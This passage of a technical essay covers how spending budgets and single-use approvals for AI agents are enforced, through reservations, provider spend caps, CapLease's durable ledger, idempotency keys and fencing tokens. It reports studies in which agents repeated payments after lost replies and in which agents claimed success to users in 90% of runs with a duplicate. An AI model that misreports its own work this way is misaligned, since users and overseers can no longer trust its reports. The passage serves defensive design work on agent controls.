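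Khan suggests periodically comparing the ledger with the provider's true charges. In the simulation where one fifth of usage was reported, a correction after every third call reduced the average excess to 22.9%. This assumes the true charges are available within three calls, which may take only a few seconds. Khan's crate doesn't include the correction. A simpler precaution is to keep the whole reservation whenever no usage report arrives. A program can drop A7 by never giving refunds, but the static estimator's efficiency was 25.5%, so a $100 budget might then buy about $25 worth of calls.

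The last assumption, A8, is that prices stay the same. If the provider raises its prices by 20% while the program uses an old price list, the bill can exceed the limit by up to 20%. Ignoring a discount doesn't push the bill over the limit. Anthropic, for example, charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently stored, so a program that ignores this discount reserves more than it needs.

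In the formula from the beginning, total cost ≤ k(B + X) + U, failures of A1, A6 and A8 raise k, and refunds based on understated charges raise X. U covers calls made outside the budget. A second program may use the same account with another key, or somebody may have copied the first key. Two copies of the same program can also each create the full budget. The first program's ledger records none of these calls, even if the program reserves money perfectly and every provider report is accurate.

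Bitcot_Kaushal describes a possible example in a support forum post, *LangSmith continues making OpenAI API calls after OpenAI billing threshold is reached*. The user reported that LangSmith, a service for testing and monitoring agents, kept calling OpenAI after the account had reached its spending threshold, and that the balance went negative. This single report is unverified, and a reply suggested that the fault lay with OpenAI's threshold rather than with LangSmith.

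### Limits that check after the call

Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps, which does little to limit spending when one step may cost a hundred times as much as another. Khan gave a retry loop a spending limit of 540 uc, or $0.0054, and ran it on three providers. With a five-step limit in CrewAI, the loop spent about 14 times the spending limit on Claude Haiku 4.5. Khan acknowledges that these step limits were never meant to control costs, but the catalogue includes people who used them for that.

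LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards requests to many providers, does count dollars. It learns the cost after each call and refuses the next one once the total has passed the limit. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it let the loop spend 168% of the limit. That sounds bad, but the excess was $0.0037. If the largest call costs c and at most w calls run at once, a check of this kind allows a total below

B + w · c.

With a $100 budget and calls that cost up to five cents each, one worker would overspend by less than five cents, but 1,000 workers could overspend by almost $50. Khan's very small limits therefore make checking afterwards look worse than it would for most real budgets, unless many calls run in parallel or a single call is expensive.

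They also affect how well Khan's own type appears to perform. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 part of the test, it kept spending within the $0.0054 limit because the first reservation exceeded that amount, so the run never started and nothing was spent.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a broader scheme. It mentions two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Each contract sets out an agent's input, output, skills, resources, time limit, success criteria and reasons for stopping. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives to others cannot exceed its own in total, and unused money returns to a shared pool.

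In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, three agents researched 50 topics with a total allowance of 100,000 model tokens per topic. They report no violations of the rule for dividing budgets, yet one agent with an allowance of 40,000 model tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Both results can hold because the rule covers how much the parent allocates, not how much each agent uses. If the other agents had used their full shares, the total could have reached 116,000.

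A second experiment shows that limits can help without being exact. Ye and Tan had agents solve 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 model tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and six rounds. Average use fell from 34,606 model tokens to 3,461. Without a token limit, the standard deviation was about 73,000, so a few runaway attempts probably account for much of the saving. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few problems. The limited agents also had fewer rounds and saw how much budget they had left, so the token limit alone can't explain the result.

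Khan describes Agent Contracts as refusing a call before it exceeds the budget, but Ye and Tan write that a contract can't prevent one expensive call from going over, since the program learns the usage only when the call returns. They also write that their cost ceilings are approximate. Khan's first comparison doesn't show which description is right, because the framework's main interface failed on every trial, so Khan used its contract definitions and wrote the enforcement separately. In a later comparison at 2,000 uc, Khan reports that Agent Contracts, a locked Python counter and the Rust type all allowed one call and refused the second.

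Khan's reservation formula partly addresses Ye and Tan's difficulty. A program can't know what a call will cost, but it can often calculate the maximum. That maximum is reliable only if the provider enforces a limit on output and the estimate of the input isn't too low.

### Spending caps on the provider's side

The provider can add up the charges from every program and every key, so it is the natural place for an overall cap. Khan recommends provider caps as the outer layer of protection because a customer's own code can't bypass them. But the providers' documentation describes caps that customers can exceed, usually by a little.

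OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a message and let requests continue, from hard limits, which make requests fail. Customers must turn on hard limits, either for a project or the whole organisation. OpenAI warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous" and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit, but it gives no figure for the delay or the excess.

The effect of a project limit has changed over time, so customers should check the current rules. In *Project limits not being respected*, an earlier thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that support staff had confirmed project limits had become only notifications. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes documentation from that period saying that requests over budget would "continue to be processed without interruption". An owner who had set a limit before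 the change could have believed it was still in force.

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about 10 minutes in enforcing project caps set in AI Studio, its tool for developers. Google charges customers for anything they spend in the meantime. An agent that spends $2 a minute could go $20 over the cap, and 500 such agents could go $10,000 over, so the delay may matter much more to some customers than to others.

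*Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google Cloud added similar caps to its billing console in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project. Actual costs usually appear on billing reports within a day but sometimes take longer, so Google estimates costs from its list prices and blocks new requests once the estimate exceeds the cap. Requests that are already running finish, and the customer pays for them. Actual costs arrive far too slowly for the correction after every third call in Khan's simulation, so a program would have to rely on estimates or wait much longer between checks.

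The caps also reset at the start of each month. An agent with a $100 cap could spend $100 on 31 July and another $100 on 1 August while working on the same job. If somebody lifts a Google Cloud cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount.

Anthropic lets customers set limits for an organisation or a workspace within it, and its *Rate limits* explains that requests fail once usage reaches the limit. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes the same kind of monthly cap for workspaces. For companies whose developers share access to Claude through a gateway, Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a daily, weekly or monthly cap for each developer. The gateway blocks a developer only after a request has passed the cap, so that request still goes through.

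| Limit | Spending it covers | When it stops a call |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's `Budget` | Calls that one program makes through the type | Before the call, if its estimated maximum doesn't fit |
| LiteLLM's budget | Calls sent through the proxy | After an earlier call has passed the limit |
| OpenAI's hard limit | A project or an organisation | After recorded spending reaches the limit and the change spreads |
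| Google Cloud's spend cap | One service in one project | After estimated spending exceeds the cap |

A budget inside the program can give one agent $2 and another $5, which a project cap can't do if both agents use the same project. A provider's cap can catch underestimates, missing usage reports and calls from other programs. It makes sense to use both and to set the provider's cap somewhat below the most the owner can afford to lose.

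It also helps to give the agent its own project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that a project limit covers only traffic billed to that project, so a key from a different project could still run up charges unless the organisation also has a limit. If someone copies a key from the agent's own project, their spending counts toward the same cap as the agent's. The thief can use up the money and stop the agent from working, but the project's bill should end close to the cap, which a budget inside the agent's program could not ensure.

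## Single-use approvals that are issued again

A budget lets an agent choose its own actions within a set limit. For riskier actions, such as sending money or deleting data, a developer may want a person to approve each one. The gatekeeper turns the approval into a single-use token and cancels the token once the agent acts. This stops one token from authorising two actions, but the gatekeeper can still create more than one token for the same approval.

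Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show how this can go wrong. A user approves one transfer of $500. The gatekeeper creates token z₁, the agent uses it, and the money moves. But the acknowledgement gets lost on its way back, so the agent doesn't know whether the transfer happened and asks to make it again. The gatekeeper would reject z₁, which it has marked as used. This is a new request, though, so it creates z₂, and the user pays $1,000 on an approval for $500. In Rust-style code:

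```
let z1 = gate.issue(&approval)?;   // a fresh single-use token
let reply = bank.transfer(z1);     // the money moves, but the reply gets lost
let z2 = gate.issue(&approval)?;   // another fresh token for the same approval
bank.transfer(z2)?;                // the money moves again
```

The compiler accepts this because the program uses each token once. The `&` lets `issue` read the approval without using it up. If the approval were a move-only value and the programmer removed the `&`, the compiler would reject the third line. This change is worth making, but it only helps while a single program holds the approval, because after a restart, or in another worker, the gatekeeper loads the approval from a database again and gets a second value for the same approval.

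Of the five premises, bounded issue has failed, as it did when Wormhole's bridge minted ether without a deposit.

### What makes two requests the same approval

To count the uses of an approval, the gatekeeper has to identify it without reference to any token. Xu and colleagues define an approval as

α = (σ, e, b).

Here σ is the action, made up of the user, the operation, all its arguments and the resource it affects. The gatekeeper puts the operation and arguments into a canonical form, so different ways of writing the same transfer give the same σ. The confirmation event e is the occasion when the user said yes, and b is how many times the user allowed the action to be performed, usually one.

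The confirmation event e distinguishes a repeat from a new instruction. Someone who pays the same $500 rent every month produces the same σ each time, so a gatekeeper that checked only σ would refuse the second month's rent. Including e gives each month its own approval. But if an app sends the user's click twice because of a bad connection, both copies must carry the same e, or one decision will create two approvals.

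The definition of the transfer leaves out the agent, the session and the task, so handing the transfer to another agent doesn't create a new transfer. The gatekeeper stores these separately to restrict who may use the approval.

Xu and colleagues then require three bounds:

- issued(α) ≤ b: the gatekeeper makes at most b uses available.
- admitted(α) ≤ b: it lets at most b uses go ahead.
- effects(α) ≤ b: the action happens in the outside world at most b times.

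The first is bounded issue. The second is linearity, which is enforced at run time across every worker and restart rather than by a compiler within one program. The third also needs complete mediation, which fails if the bank carries out one admitted request twice.

### Issued, Prepared and Committed

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a record of each approval in a database that survives crashes. Each permitted use is a slot in that record. For the $500 transfer there is one slot, and it goes through these steps:

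1. The gatekeeper checks that the confirmation covers the action and creates a record with the slot marked Issued. The database allows only one record for each pair (σ, e), so a repeated request gets the existing record back, with whatever remains of its budget.
2. The gatekeeper changes the slot from Issued to Prepared in one indivisible step. If two workers try at the same moment, only one succeeds. This step also produces an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise repeats of a request.
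3. The gatekeeper sends the transfer to the bank with the key.
4. The bank's receipt includes the key. The gatekeeper checks it and marks the slot Committed.

The key is k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), a hash of the record's identifier ν, the slot number j and the tool's name. Every retry of the same slot therefore has the same key, even if the agent has restarted and lost its memory.

The Prepared state exists because the gatekeeper and the bank have separate databases and can't update both in one step. A crash can fall at any point between them:

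| When the crash happens | Slot | Has the money moved? | What a retry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Issued | No | Makes the transfer |
| After preparation, before the bank acts | Prepared | No | Makes the transfer |
| After the bank acts, before the receipt arrives | Prepared | Yes | Gets the earlier result from the bank |
| After commitment | Committed | Yes | Nothing, because the slot is used up |

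The gatekeeper can't distinguish the middle two rows, but resending the request with the same key is right in both cases. In the $500 example, the lost acknowledgement leaves the slot Prepared. When the agent asks again, the gatekeeper resends the original request, and the bank replies that it has already made the transfer.

A user can revoke the approval only while the slot is Issued, because after that the request may already have been sent. If an agent delegates the transfer to another agent, the second agent's permission comes out of the first agent's budget, so both agents can't use it.

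### Receivers that ignore or forget the key

The proof that CapLease respects the three bounds is a chain,

effects(α) ≤ admitted(α) ≤ issued(α) ≤ b,

and the gatekeeper can enforce every link except the first. If the bank ignores the key, it treats the retry in the third row of the table as a new transfer. The ledger still shows one approval and one admitted use, but $1,000 has left the account. Xu and colleagues tested a receiver of this kind as a control, and it did produce duplicates.

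With such a receiver, the gatekeeper can choose never to retry a Prepared slot. That usually enforces the limit, at the risk that the transfer never happens. But some networks deliver a message twice on their own, and the gatekeeper can't prevent that.

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) draws the same distinction between spending a token once and causing an effect once. PACE checks each of an agent's tool calls just before it runs. For distributed systems, it specifies "one-shot token use, not exactly-once delivery without adapter support". An adapter is the code that connects PACE to a particular tool. PACE would write a record to disk before sending each call. If a crash left no such record, PACE would not have sent the call and could safely cancel it. If there was a record but no reply, PACE would mark the outcome as unknown. The version the researchers tested did not include this part of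 the design.

Many payment companies honour idempotency keys, but only for a limited time. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. If an agent crashes at 5 p.m. on Friday with a slot in the Prepared state, and somebody restarts it at 9 a.m. on Monday, CapLease's rule is to resend the request with the same key. After 64 hours, neither company is certain to recognise the key, so the user may pay twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises clients to stop retrying after 24 hours and instead find out what happened to the original request. A gatekeeper therefore needs a retry deadline for each receiver that is shorter than the time that receiver keeps keys.

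Stripe also compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ, so an agent that changes the amount on its second attempt doesn't create a second charge.

Protocols designed for agents are adopting the same mechanism. ACP, which lets agents check out through merchants' existing payment systems, uses idempotency, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026).

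Some actions need no key because a repeat fails by itself. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), Song Xu, who did not work on CapLease, compared three operations after a lost or delayed response. Systems that simply retried repeated every added alert and every ticket update, but none of the changes to a case's status. The service accepted a status change only if the case still had a stated earlier status, which was no longer true after the first attempt succeeded. A bank could do something similar by accepting a transfer only if the balance is still what the client last saw.

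### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions, ending each action in four different kinds of uncertainty. They ran every combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The agent made an equivalent request again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| What the agent experienced | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
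| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behaviour doesn't come from one badly trained model. But the 39.8% is an average of four conditions run equally often, and it applies only after an uncertain outcome, which every run included by design. Nobody has published how often actions end that way in real use. If one in a thousand did, and agents behaved as they did in the test, about four actions in 10,000 would lead to a repeated request.

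A repeated request also does not necessarily repeat the effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) counted effects in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. After a lost acknowledgement, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%.

Li's agents could look up what the service had done, and each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for failures that a look-up could resolve, and most of the increase came from the weaker models. So the best current agents handle the $500 example well if they can check the account and are told to act exactly once. But a gatekeeper that relied on the agent to avoid duplicates would depend on the agent it is supposed to limit.

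### Why checking before a retry isn't enough

It is sensible to check before retrying, and software can enforce this. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a wrapper around an agent's tools that checked the external state before allowing a retry, which substantially reduced duplicates.

The method fails when the first request is still on its way. Li proves that checking cannot fix this for a service without keys. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes when a request is lost, which means it must resend the request within that time. Now suppose the original request is only slow and takes effect after eleven minutes. Until then, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent still resends it within ten minutes, and both requests take effect. The agent can avoid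 this only if it knows the maximum delay, because it can then wait that long before checking. Li points out that few services document one.

The six leading models duplicated 0.5% of actions after a lost acknowledgement, 56% when the request was merely slow, and 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In the last case, the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check.

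A check that can't see pending requests may even increase duplicates. The leading models' duplicate rate was around 30% for actions they could look up, but 13% for actions they couldn't, because they usually asked a human operator about those instead. Li also tested a software guard that told the agent it would verify before any retry. With the guard, one strong model asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate after slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

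Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of runs without any prompting, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Nearly all the remaining failures came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. Two agents invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action.

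*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) reports another way for a model to get the key wrong. It counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or there is proof that the original request has ended without any effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds nothing proves neither. Models saw the correct key together with a useless one. When the prompt called the useless key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna picked the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions, picked the useless one in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly 39 times. Two related models were right every time. The test covers four invented software tasks, so it shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

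CapLease avoids all of these mistakes because the gatekeeper computes the key from its own record, so the model never has to choose one. The gatekeeper also has to control any retries below it. In Li's tests, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when a client library silently retried failed requests, as many libraries do by default.

Whatever caused the duplicate, the agent's report is little help afterwards. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent told the user that it had completed the task.

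### Comparing CapLease with other defences

Xu and colleagues ran several published defences on 282 workflows, each of which included an unauthorised first action, a second use of the same token and a request for a new token under a used approval. The table shows how often each defence let these through:

| Defence | Unauthorised first action | Second use of one token | New token for a used approval |
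|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figures follow from what the defences are designed to do. Progent applies rules about which tools an agent may use, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks an agent's authority just before it acts. All three decide whether an action is allowed, but none counts how often it has happened. CapLease alone would do badly in the first column, so the researchers combine it with a separate check. The table suggests that a gatekeeper needs to check both whether an action is allowed and how often it has happened.

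*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most closely related system. A separate custodian holds the user's secrets. The user authorises a specific operation, and the custodian performs it without showing the agent a reusable key, which also addresses most of the ways that API keys leak. In the comparison, SUDP rejected every second use of a grant but issued a new grant for the same confirmation. Whether it issues a new grant depends on how the system asks for approval. If every new grant needed a new signature from the user, the agent couldn't obtain a second one by itself.

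The most informative row is the last, which shows Server Ledger, a second system that Xu and colleagues built for comparison. CapLease gives the agent's software a signed document that lists the action, the budget and the expiry date, while Server Ledger gives it only a reference to a server record. Both use the same database, uniqueness rule and states, and neither failed any of the ten kinds of replay, delegation and revocation test that the researchers ran on each action. The protection therefore comes from the durable record, and the form of the token adds nothing to it. The signed document may still be convenient, since other components can read what it permits, but nobody can use it without checking the ledger first.

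So the ledger must also never return to an earlier state. If an administrator restores yesterday's backup, approvals used today may become available again, whatever form their tokens take. Xu and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

Further tests support the design under that assumption. The researchers killed and restarted the system on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. With a receiver that honoured keys, no used approval became valid again and no action happened twice. They also tried budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses, and found no violations in 7,896 tests. All 1,128 legitimate budgets in those tests remained fully usable, so CapLease wasn't avoiding violations by refusing everything.

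Song Xu's study of a different system gives this some independent support. On each of two operating systems, simpler designs repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, while the full design never did. When the step that queries the receiver was switched off, the system still never repeated the action, but it couldn't tell whether the action had taken place after any of the 100 crashes that followed it. An idempotency key prevents the second transfer, but somebody still has to resend the request or query the bank to learn whether the first went through. The trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about rates.

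Keeping durable records slows the system somewhat. CapLease's three database steps take 0.92 milliseconds on average. Song Xu's full system, which also stores tamper-evident records of each action, handled 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest design. Most agents choose actions that need a person's approval far less often than that. A more serious drawback is that the system doesn't mark an action as finished without its evidence. When Song Xu simulated failures in writing that evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

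### Equivalent actions that look different

A language model rarely generates the same wording twice for the same request. The first version might be to send "$500 to Ana Ruiz" and a later one to send 50,000 cents to her account number. The gatekeeper has to recognise these as the same action and treat a payment to a different Ana Ruiz as a separate one.

Xu and colleagues tested this with 324 pairs of calls that have the same effect and 324 pairs that don't, across 27 high-risk tools. At first, 13.9% of the equivalent pairs passed as different actions. Rules written for each tool reduced that to 0.9% (three pairs) and never merged two different actions, a mistake that would have blocked a legitimate payment. But someone has to write these rules for every tool, and the 0.9% may not hold for an agent looking for a phrasing the rules miss.

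In CapLease, a disguised repeat shouldn't go straight through, because the gatekeeper also checks that the user's confirmation covers the action. The repeat would look like a new action, so the user would see a new confirmation question. But a user who has seen no sign that the first transfer worked may well say yes again, which creates a new confirmation event and a valid second approval. A gatekeeper could reduce this risk by showing any unresolved transfer to the same recipient next to the question.

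Refusing a request also leaves the agent with an unfinished task. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents completed 9 safely when the gatekeeper simply refused, 37 when it gave structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan.

### Wrong labels on tools

The gatekeeper starts this counting only if it classifies an action as risky. To do so, it relies on a description of each tool, which includes whether the tool only reads data or changes something. When Xu and colleagues deliberately marked tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security tests (97.1%) ended in an unsafe action. The rate was 94.1% when text from outside sources was treated as if the user had written it. With correct descriptions, there were no unsafe actions. Since the tests consist largely of attacks, these figures describe what happens when an attacker encounters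 a wrong label, and don't estimate how many labels are wrong.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem. In a test with 27 high-risk tools, attackers changed each tool's label to make it look harmless. A gatekeeper that allowed unsigned labels accepted all 27, while one that required signed labels rejected them all. But a signature only shows that nobody has altered the label since its author signed it. If the author mislabeled a transfer as a harmless look-up, the gatekeeper will verify the signature and treat the transfer as a look-up, so it will never request an approval that it could count.

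## Budget refunded after a timeout, and payments that complete late

When a payment request gets no reply, CapLease keeps the approval tied to the original request until a receipt arrives. A simpler program waits for a fixed time, treats the request as failed, and returns the money it set aside to the budget. If the payment then completes, somebody may already have spent that money on something else.

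### Three payments on a budget of two

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator may make two payments of one unit each. It passes one unit to worker A and one to worker B.

| Step | Unspent | Reserved | Spent | Payments actually made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator gives A and B one unit each | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
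| B makes a payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit, sends a payment request and gets no reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The controller times out, declares A dead and refunds the unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B receives the refunded unit and makes a second payment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A's payment completes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The three ledger columns add up to two in every row, and each local calculation looks correct. The coordinator handed out 1 + 1 units from a budget of two. B held one unit before each of its payments. The refund returned one unit for a request with no recorded payment. At the end, the ledger shows two units spent, but three payments have gone through.

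Linear and affine types don't catch this. In Khan's single-process Rust budget, the timeout handler could report a charge of zero and get the whole reservation back, and the program would still use every budget value at most once. The bounded-issue premise fails because the tokens for A's unit, B's unit and the refund add up to three. Idempotency keys don't help either, since the three payments are separate and have different keys.

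A longer timeout makes the problem rarer but can't eliminate it, because the controller still can't distinguish a slow payment from a lost request.

The excess can also grow well beyond one unit. Suppose a service keeps making payments for ten minutes while all its replies get lost. A worker with a $10 budget sends a $10 payment, waits 30 seconds, gets its refund and moves on to a different payment. It can make 20 payments, totaling $200, before replies start getting through again.

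### Ledger conservation and effect conservation

Zhu and Wang separate two conditions that the example satisfies and breaks respectively. The first, ledger conservation, requires every unit of the budget to be in exactly one place:

Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued.

Units in transit are moving between workers, and neither worker may spend them. Reserved units belong to a request that has not been sent yet. Quarantined units belong to a request that may have been sent and whose outcome is unknown. Committed units have been spent, and forfeited units are permanently unusable. If a budget covers several things, such as dollars and a number of calls, the equation holds for each one.

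The second condition, effect conservation, is about what happens outside the ledger. Call the ledger's record of one attempted payment an operation. Every effect ι must have exactly one operation o that covers it, meaning that the operation matches the effect and still has budget charged for it:

∀ι ∃!o : Covered(ι, o).

No operation may cover two effects, and the total exposure must stay within the budget:

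Σ (actual charges of settled effects) + Σ (maximum charges of uncertain operations) ≤ Issued.

In the example, the refund removed the unit that covered A's payment. When the payment completed, no operation covered it, although the ledger still balanced.

Conversely, the ledger can be wrong when the payments are correct. Suppose a bug credits a unit twice, but the job ends before anyone spends the extra one. The ledger no longer adds up, but every payment has its own operation and the total is within the budget.

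To get from a balanced ledger to a limit on real payments, Zhu and Wang assume that every payment passes through a gateway, the last checkpoint before the receiver, and that the ledger sets money aside before the request leaves. They then need four more conditions, and they show with a budget of one unit that dropping any of them allows overspending:

| Condition dropped | How one unit pays for too much |
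|---|---|
| Only one worker owns each unit | Two workers reserve the same unit, and each makes a payment with a valid key |
| One operation causes at most one effect | The receiver makes two payments for one request |
| Receipts state the full charge | A payment costs one unit, but its receipt reports zero, so the ledger returns the unit |
| The gateway blocks old requests before anyone reuses their money | The gateway accepts an old request after its unit has gone to another worker |

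### Keeping uncertain money charged

The proposed protocol never treats silence as evidence that a payment failed. It handles each payment as follows:

1. The ledger moves the largest amount the payment could cost from available to reserved. In the same database transaction, it saves the payment's details and key.
2. The ledger moves that amount to quarantined and signs a permit for this one request.
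3. The request goes to the gateway, which checks the permit before accepting it.
4. If a signed receipt arrives, the ledger commits the actual charge and returns the rest. If the gateway proves that the payment didn't happen and never will, the ledger returns everything.
5. If neither arrives, the money stays in quarantine.

Like CapLease, the ledger saves its record before sending the request. A crash between the two steps can lock up money for a request that was never sent, but no payment can go out unless money has been set aside for it.

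Keeping reserved and quarantined amounts separate helps with crash recovery. The ledger can safely release a reserved amount if its own records prove that the request was never ready to send. A clean-up job that released every pending amount would also release money for requests already sent.

Receipts can release part of a reservation. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an operation reserves 1,000 cents and three calls. The receipt reports a charge of 730 cents and one call, so the ledger returns 270 cents and two calls. If the same receipt arrives again, nothing changes. If a different receipt later reports a charge of 820 cents, the ledger rejects it and flags it for investigation.

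An administrator can also give up on an uncertain payment and forfeit its money. A receipt that arrives later goes into the record, but the ledger keeps the forfeited money unavailable.

Under these rules, the first three rows of the example stay the same. When A's request times out, its unit goes on being charged, so the ledger refuses B's second payment. What happens next depends on A's request:

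- If A's payment completes, its receipt moves the unit from quarantined to committed. Two payments have used two units.
- If the gateway proves that A's payment can't happen, the unit becomes available and B can spend it. Again there are two payments.
- If nobody can find out, B has made one payment and the other unit remains locked up.

The guarantee requires allowing the third outcome, which a malicious worker can exploit by starting payments that never resolve. The worker can lock up only its own share of the budget, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each worker can reserve.

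A system can avoid the race more simply by not giving refunds. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a budget for the risk that agents' actions create. Its design reserves a cautious estimate for each action and records any unused part as data for later pricing instead of refunding it immediately. This is safe, but it wastes a lot of budget when estimates are high, as they were in Khan's tests.

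If the owner can tolerate overspending by a known amount, a gatekeeper could refund the budget after timeouts until those refunds reached a fixed total, then stop. With a $100 budget and a $10 limit on such refunds, late payments could raise total spending to at most $110.

### Leases that expire without the holder's knowledge

Finding no record of a payment doesn't prove that it will never happen, since the request may still be on its way. Zhu and Wang's solution comes from older work on leases.

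*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In one example, a workstation runs a program stored on a file server and receives a ten-second lease on the file. During that time, it can reuse its local copy without checking with the server whether the file has changed. Anyone who wants to replace the file must wait until the workstation approves the change or the lease expires, so if the workstation crashes, the wait is at most ten seconds.

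Gray and Cheriton used measurements from a working system to estimate that even a ten-second lease on an unshared file would need 90% fewer messages to keep copies consistent than asking the server every time.

The method relies on clocks. The holder has to subtract the time the lease took to arrive, and an allowance ε for clock error, from the server's term:

usable term = max(0, server's term − delivery time − ε).

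If delivery takes 0.1 seconds and the clocks may disagree by 0.1 seconds, the workstation can use a ten-second lease for 9.8 seconds. If the clocks disagree by more than that, the workstation may use an old copy after the server has changed the file.

Expiry becomes more dangerous when one service grants the lease and another holds the data. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that locks a file, reads it, changes it and writes it back. The lock is a lease, so that a crashed program can't hold it forever. But the program may pause partway through, for example while its runtime reclaims memory, and such pauses have occasionally lasted minutes. The lease expires, another program takes the lock, and the first program resumes and writes to the file as if it still held the lock. HBase, a distributed database, used to have this bug.

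Checking the time just before writing doesn't prevent a late write, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Even if the program never pauses, the network can delay its request. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

A timeout refund has the same structure. Worker A holds a right to pay, and the controller takes it back after receiving no response from A for some time, but A has already sent the payment request.

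### A rising number that the resource checks

The fix is to number the leases and have the storage service check the numbers. Kleppmann's example goes like this:

1. Client 1 takes the lock and receives the number 33. It pauses, and its lease expires.
2. Client 2 takes the lock and receives 34. It writes to the file, sending 34 with the request, and the storage service records 34 as the highest number it has seen.
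3. Client 1 wakes up and sends its write with 33. The storage service rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

This number is called a fencing token, although it's an ordinary integer that any program can copy. The storage service compares the numbers, so the protection works even if client 1 doesn't know that its lease has expired. Android's fdsan, by contrast, keeps its ownership tags in the process that uses the file. The developers of etcd, a database that programs often use to coordinate locks, publish two small programs that reproduce the late write and then block it with a fencing token.

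Suppose client 2 has the number 34 but hasn't yet sent it to the storage service. The highest number the service has recorded is still 33 or lower, so a late write from client 1 would go through. If client 2 had already read the file without sending its number, it would then overwrite client 1's change with a version based on the old contents. Kleppmann therefore recommends sending the number with every access made under the lock, including reads.

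The numbers also have to keep rising when machines fail. A counter on one machine is lost if that machine fails, and separate counters on several machines can get out of sync. Kleppmann advised against Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, because it relies on risky assumptions about clocks and delays. Redlock also has no fencing tokens, and its random values can't show which lock is newer. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusion.

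For budgets, Zhu and Wang put the check at the gateway and require it to be in place before anyone can reuse the money. Suppose A's request carries the number 1. To recover A's unit, the controller has the gateway raise its minimum request number to 2. From then on, the gateway rejects any request numbered 1 that it hasn't already accepted. It then checks its records to see whether it had already accepted A's request. If it had, the payment may still complete, so the unit stays charged. If it hadn't, the payment can never happen, and the gateway signs a certificate that allows the refund.

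Both steps are necessary. If the minimum weren't raised, A's request could arrive just after the gateway had found no record of it. The look-up is needed because the gateway might already have accepted the request, and raising the minimum doesn't cancel accepted requests.

The certificate's reliability depends on the gateway's information. If the gateway forwards a payment to a bank and the bank's reply gets lost, the gateway can't determine what happened unless the bank lets it look up the result. Zhu and Wang therefore distinguish three kinds of receiver. One that recognises repeated requests, blocks old ones and answers look-ups supports the full guarantee. One that only sends receipts still allows a safe limit, but money for payments with unknown outcomes may stay locked up permanently. With the third kind, the only evidence is the agent's own report, so the ledger can balance without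 establishing what the agent spent.

Some current systems still let reservations expire. *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents and replaying their runs, admits a new call only if

settled use + active reservations + estimate for the new call ≤ limit.

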